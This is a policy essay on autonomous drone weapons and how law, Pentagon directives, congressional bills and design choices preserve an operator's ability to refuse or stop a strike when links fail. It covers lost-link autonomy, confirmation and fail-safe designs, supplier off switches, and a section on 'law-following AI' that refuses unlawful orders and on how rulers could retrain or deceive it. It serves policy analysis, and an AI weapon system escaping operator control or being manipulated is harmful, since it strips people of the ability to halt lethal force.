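Shany and Shereshevsky think that human-rights law is a firmer basis than the law of war for requiring human control of weapons generally. When both apply in a war, the law of war usually takes priority on targeting because it is more specific. But it has no rule about whether a person must be in control. They argue that human-rights law can fill this gap, as some scholars say it does for privacy, another subject on which the law of war has few rules. They rely partly on General Comment 36, under which the right to life includes a life with dignity, and states should not use autonomous weapons unless they have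 established that doing so respects that right.

Shany sat on the committee when it adopted that comment, but he and Shereshevsky make only a modest claim. They accept that the duty is "in doubt", because the committee raised difficult questions about autonomous weapons without answering them. They also accept that a strong enough reason could outweigh the duty, for example if a weapon followed the law of war better than people do. Their case is easier to make for weapons used at home, because human-rights law becomes more relevant further from a battlefield.

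That gives governments a reason to describe their opponents as an enemy army. Haiti's strikes are easier to justify legally if the country is at war with its gangs, since an army doesn't have to try to arrest enemy fighters first. The UN human rights office has not accepted this. Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland report that the office said some or even most of the drone and helicopter attacks could be "targeted killings", and that such operations should aim to arrest the person. In November 2026 the office's head, Volker Türk, repeated that security forces in Haiti may use lethal force only as a last resort, according to a UN News report reproduced in *Haiti and Civilian Protection...or Lack thereof...November 2026* (Carroll, 2026). Calling people terrorists, as Khamenei did, does not create a war either. Whether a war exists depends on how organised the two sides are and how intense the fighting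 is.

### Governments that break the law

A general comment will not deter a ruler who is ready to massacre protesters. Iran joined the covenant in 1975. By 2020 the constitutions of 184 of the UN's 193 member states protected the right to peaceful assembly, but many of those states shoot at peaceful assemblies. Haiti's government has not gone nearly as far, but in its report on early 2026, BINUH said it had no information that the authorities had opened any investigation into deaths from operations by police or contractors, including the deaths of children.

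The law can still make repression riskier for governments and contractors, though it doesn't protect people during an attack. Amnesty International believes that Iran cut off the internet to conceal its crimes, and a government that hides its killings presumably expects consequences if people find out. Haiti's government depends on foreign money and troops, so it has more reason than Iran's to listen when the UN complains. A contractor may also one day want to work, travel or keep a bank account in a country whose courts might pursue a case against them.

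During a crackdown, the law has to work through the people who carry out the order. A reluctant police officer can cite it as a more respectable reason to refuse than fear or squeamishness, and perhaps as a defence at a court-martial. It has little effect on willing officers, and Iran seems to have had plenty of those. Fallback autonomy removes this last legal check if the link fails, because the weapon can then strike even if a reluctant officer would have refused.

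## Rules and designs that keep refusal possible

For ten years, a Pentagon rule limited what an armed drone could do after losing contact with its operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to make sure that, if communications failed or became poor, the weapon would not select and attack any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not contain this rule.

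The old rule, set by the 2012 directive, protected an operator's choice of target but not the chance to reconsider it. In the imaginary flight, the drone could still have hit the truck at minute 40 because the operator had selected it at minute 10. The rule barred the drone from selecting a different truck on its own, though three senior officials could approve a weapon that broke the rule.

| Situation | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
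| --- | --- | --- |
| The link fails and the weapon finishes an attack on a target its operator selected | Allowed without senior review | Allowed without senior review |
| The link fails and the weapon selects a new target | Explicitly barred unless senior officials approve | Not mentioned, but a weapon with such a mode generally needs senior approval |
| The weapon cannot finish within its limits | It must stop or "seek" operator input; the only limit is time | It must stop or "obtain" operator input; the limits include time, area and other conditions |
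| Someone wants to skip the senior review because of an urgent military need | The three reviewing officials may ask for a waiver | Any one of four officials may ask for a waiver |

### What the missing sentence changes

A drone that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 directive requires senior review of weapons with such a mode. If a company openly proposed to build one, the outcome would be much the same as before.

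The difference is clearer for a drone that nobody meant to seek targets after losing contact. Under the 2012 rule, testers had a specific requirement to check. They could cut the link and see whether the drone attacked anything new. The 2023 exemption from senior review depends on how people *intend* the weapon to function. If a software fault made a drone seek targets after losing contact, testers could no longer point to a sentence about that exact problem. They could still object that the drone did not work as anticipated, and the directive lists jamming among the causes of failure that designers must guard against.

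An earlier form of the duty to stop or get input from an operator already existed in 2012, so the duty is not a replacement for the old rule. The change from "seek" to "obtain" could still matter, because a drone can seek an answer without receiving one. On that reading, the 2023 directive requires a weapon that has reached its limits to stop if no answer comes. Losing the link is one of those limits only if a commander makes it one, so a drone that loses its link may carry on if it can still reach the truck on time and inside its permitted area.

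Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, reviewed the new text for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) describes another change that affects refusal. The old directive exempted some defensive weapons from senior review if they protected a base or vehicle with people in it. Those people could walk over and shut down a malfunctioning weapon even if its communications were jammed. The new exemptions apply only to weapons that attack equipment, but they also cover weapons with nobody nearby to shut them down, including some that defend other uncrewed vehicles.

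Horowitz told reporters that the revision made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", and that it was done then because a rule requires the department to renew, update or cancel directives every ten years (Breaking Defense, 2023). An official also explained particular words to campaigners, saying, for example, that the department had removed "control" in several places because people kept asking how it differed from "judgment" (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

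No official seems to have explained why the sentence about lost communications was removed. The most likely reason is that the drafters thought the new wording about autonomous modes made it unnecessary. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than a secret plan to remove operators' control over drones, because the same revision tightened some rules. It added the limit on area and specified when a modified weapon needs a new review.

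Readers have often thought the directive stricter than it is. In 2021 a four-star American general said he thought current policy required a person in any decision to use lethal force against another human. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* states that there is no such requirement. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, stresses that the directive prohibits no type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny.

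Outsiders also have a hard time telling how much scrutiny there has been. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. More recently, a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

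### The update that is overdue

By early December there was still no public sign of the updated directive that the White House ordered in its memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11. The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to have working by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists several of the command's milestones, and a new directive is not among them. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never become public.

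Parts of the memorandum would favour an operator who wants to stop a strike. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can do either with a drone that has lost its link, so a strict reading would rule out much fallback autonomy. But the memorandum also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the definition was probably not meant to prohibit weapons that the Pentagon wants for jammed battlefields. The definition of "chain of command" refers to "a lawful objective", which leaves room for a subordinate to refuse an unlawful order.

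The memorandum is stricter with suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also may not make major changes to the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The dispute with Anthropic prompted this rule, but it would also cover the maker of a drone's targeting software.

Apart from the democratic objection to a supplier's veto, an off switch held by suppliers is a practical risk, because an enemy who stole the codes could ground a whole force. The rule does not affect the operator's power to stop a weapon. Its effect on refusals that a company builds in before delivery is less clear. An AI system that declines an unlawful order might be working as the government agreed when it bought the system, or officials might decide that its maker had found a way to "prevent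 use".

### What Congress has proposed

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to warn against a rushed update (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He argued that weaker safeguards could lead to the deaths of American troops or of civilians in allied countries, which might then close their bases to US forces. He added that an enemy could provoke such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego praised the existing directive for ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", but none of the six questions he asked Hegseth to answer by 26 June was about weapons that lose contact.

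Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* deals with the problem more directly. It would require mechanisms that let commanders or operators intervene in an attack or end it, and "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when an enemy is jamming the weapon. It would also require records of what operators did, tests under jamming, and a central collection of incidents, including failures that affect an operator's control.

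The main weakness of Kelly's bill is that the duties that matter most here apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that intervention is not appropriate for a drone designed to strike without a link. The bill also requires these features only "to the maximum extent practicable". Jamming removes manual control, and to restore it, designers would need a cable, a second radio that the enemy had not jammed, or a drone that waited for the link to return.

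The bill would protect operators from reprisals if they reported doubts about a weapon's reliability or its controls. It contains no similar protection for an operator who refuses a strike. The records it requires might show that a commander had cut a link on purpose, but they would also let a vengeful commander identify the operator who pressed the stop button.

Much of Kelly's text went into the draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene, and include a fail-safe for manual control. The draft would also forbid the use of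 AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

This language largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it, which gave it better prospects than most of the rival proposals. It still had to pass the full Senate, go through negotiations with the House and get the president's signature. The same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology and gave much of the checking to the department's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

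### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. By early 2023, more than 70 countries wanted a new treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States opposed negotiating a new treaty and had proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, with little success.

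The convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

The convention's expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Any new protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and it might miss much of what matters for refusal. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has proposed that operators should be able to intervene in time and deactivate autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A drone that finishes an attack on a truck its operator picked would probably fall outside that definition, even though the operator can no longer stop it.

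A protocol would also do little for protesters, because the convention covers civil wars and wars between states but expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances.

### Making a weapon wait for permission

Designers can protect refusal without waiting for a treaty by making the weapon stop unless the operator confirms the strike. The operator can then refuse until the last moment, even by not answering, and a commander who cuts the link to get around a reluctant operator cancels the strike. In the invented model where links fail on 30% of missions, this design cancelled 30 of every 100 strikes ordered, including 24 that the operator wanted. The weapon also needs a safe way to stop, since an explosive drone that falls can maim anyone underneath, as one did in Martissant.

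A ruler could undo this protection by changing a setting or, just as easily, by giving the controls to a more willing operator.

Authorisation that expires is a less drastic version. The operator confirms the attack from time to time, and each confirmation lasts for a fixed period. Suppose that in the imaginary flight the operator last confirms at minute 24, just before the jamming starts. If a confirmation lasts five minutes, it runs out at minute 29 and the drone breaks off the attack. If it lasts twenty minutes, it is still valid at minute 40, when the drone hits the truck.

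Letting a drone's authorisation to strike run for only a short period after it loses its link would do little to hinder an army near the front. A drone that loses its link 300 metres from the target needs only about eleven more seconds to reach it. Fifteen seconds of authorisation would let it finish, while still stopping a drone with a quarter of an hour left to fly. The operator could no longer steer the drone away from a child in those last seconds, but would keep nearly all the time in which a person might reconsider an order. The limit would hinder an army mainly on long flights, where drones would often have to turn back.

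Confirming has to remain a real decision, because confirmations that the operator's computer sends automatically show only that the computer is on. This safeguard is especially easy to remove quietly, since somebody can change fifteen seconds to fifteen hours without changing how the drone looks.

In substance, the 2012 rule limited a drone to a target its operator had selected. Under this limit, the operator can refuse to select anyone, and the drone cannot attack somebody whom no person has looked at. But an operator who changes their mind after the link fails cannot stop the attack. The limit is a bigger drawback when the target can move. A warehouse will still be there in fifteen minutes, but a truck may drive away, and the drone must then give up even if another enemy truck is parked nearby. Its software must also be able to tell the two trucks apart.

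This limit may exist only in the unit's orders. A ruler who wanted a drone like the Altius, described in Just Security, to find and attack targets on its own might need only to change those orders.

### Keeping the operator connected

A fibre-optic cable leaves the operator more power to refuse than any of these settings, because the operator can turn the drone away until the moment of impact. A commander also can't blame a lost signal on enemy jamming, though someone could still unplug the cable.

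A fibre-optic drone has to carry its whole spool, which leaves less room for explosives and batteries. Common spools in 2025 held roughly 10 to 20 kilometres of fibre. Some drones went much farther, but a cable can't replace the radio on a Hornet, which flies more than 200 kilometres. The fibre can also snag or snap, so designers still have to decide what the drone will do when that happens. Each drone normally needs its own operator, a serious drawback for an army short of people.

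A ruler could avoid this safeguard by buying drones with radios. But one who feared a mutiny might prefer the cable, since it lets loyal officers watch an attack and call it off. Cable-guided drones may receive less scrutiny under American policy than others, because the directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones.

### Giving more people a say

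Armies could require several people to agree before a launch, as some do for nuclear weapons. Each person might hold part of a code, so no one could arm the drone alone. If three people each refused 20% of strikes and decided independently, all three would agree to about 51% of strikes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), compared with 80% for one person. A commander who wanted to kill prisoners would have to persuade or deceive all three.

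When three people must consent, any of them can block a strike for bad reasons, or they may take so long to agree that the target leaves. These risks might be acceptable for a drone on a two-hour flight to a distant city, but a crew with enemy soldiers running toward it cannot wait for two more signatures. People who consent in advance also cannot take into account what the camera reveals later, such as bound prisoners at minute 35.

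A ruler would not have to remove this safeguard openly. Three cousins could hold the three parts of the code.

Independent control over declaring a link lost is meant to guard against a more specific danger, that someone cuts the link deliberately. A drone that has really lost its link cannot receive a declaration, so the decision would have to come before launch. An officer outside the commander's unit could confirm that the enemy was jamming a certain area and enable fallback autonomy there for the next hour. Everywhere else, a drone that lost its link would have to stop. The same officer, rather than the commander, would set how many seconds without contact count as a loss.

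In the model with a 30% failure rate, this might reduce the share of strikes that bypass a refusal from 20%, if a commander can cut the link at will, toward the 6% that accidents cause. The share could not fall below 6%, because real jamming would continue. A commander could still cut links inside the approved area, though logs from nearby radios might later show that those radios were working normally. The military would face some delay and would lose strikes wherever the officer failed to foresee jamming. A ruler who appoints both the commander and the independent officer could easily defeat the arrangement, but a disloyal or murderous commander lower down would find it harder.

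### Machines that refuse

Another approach is to have the machine refuse. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), argue that designers should make AI agents refuse orders to break important laws, even orders from the person in charge. They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that will commit crimes for their user where a human official or soldier might refuse.

Applied to weapons, this is the only design here that could prevent a crime after the link failed. A drone able to recognise bound prisoners could turn away at minute 35 whether or not its operator could reach it. It would not spare the soldier washing his hair in a tub, because killing him is lawful.

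The software would need to be much more capable than a simple target lock, which follows a shape without detecting what it is doing. A small, cheap drone may not have the computing power for this, so a law-following system is more likely to run at headquarters, where it could refuse to plan an attack on a peaceful crowd. Mistaken refusals would prevent lawful strikes, and enemies would try to cause such refusals, perhaps by posing as prisoners whenever they heard a drone.

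A ruler could also defeat a system designed to refuse plainly unlawful orders. Engineers could retrain it or replace it with a more obedient one. Officials could feed it false information, such as records that list prisoners as fighters, or rewrite the law it was supposed to follow. In the United States, the rule against suppliers who can "prevent use" may make companies reluctant to offer such a system. The government could settle the matter by asking for such refusals in its contracts, which would be consistent with the memorandum's reference to lawful objectives.

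None of these designs can stop a ruler who controls the army, the factories and the programmers, but some would force that ruler to involve more people, any of whom might leak the change or refuse to make it. Reprogramming ten thousand drones leaves more witnesses than telephoning one commander. A foreign supplier could add another obstacle by locking the drones' lost-link behaviour before sale, although a capable buyer might eventually break the lock. The 2023 directive allows exports of autonomous weapons under the ordinary rules for arms sales and does not require sellers to include such a lock.

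### Whether caution rewards jamming

The main military objection to these cautious settings is still that they reward jamming. In the Modern War Institute article that proposes permission states, Oktenli replies in part that a weapon should lose only the permissions for which the evidence has failed.

When only the radio fails, the drone's evidence about the truck is as good as before, but it lacks evidence that the operator still wants the truck destroyed. Oktenli's principle therefore protects refusal only if designers also require evidence of the operator's continuing consent. Oktenli includes "operator status" among the conditions designers might choose, but leaves them to decide for each mission.

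On a badly jammed front, requiring that consent would prevent most strikes. If 70% of links failed in the invented model, an army whose drones stopped whenever they lost the link would carry out only 24 of every 100 ordered strikes. With fallback autonomy, it would carry out 94. Of the 70 extra strikes, operators would have wanted 56 and refused 14. No army in Ukraine's position would give up 56 attacks on an invader to preserve those 14 refusals, especially as the real number of refusals may be far smaller.

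The army could still vary the rule by place and target. It might allow fallback autonomy against a tank a few hundred metres away on an empty battlefield, and forbid it in a town or on a long flight. An enemy might respond by moving its jammers and trucks into towns, where the stricter rule would protect them, but armies already face this problem with every rule that protects civilians. Jamming is also risky for the enemy, because a jammer gives away its position by transmitting, and an army can attack it with artillery or a missile that homes in on the signal.

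The objection is much weaker for weapons that governments use at home, where opponents seldom have jammers. If only 2% of links fail, requiring a live link stops about two of every 100 ordered strikes. A government could easily accept that loss, and the requirement would protect the public from any commander tempted to cut a link on purpose. But Human Rights Watch notes that the Pentagon's directive does not apply to American police or border agencies, so it offers no protection in the setting where requiring a live link would stop the fewest strikes.
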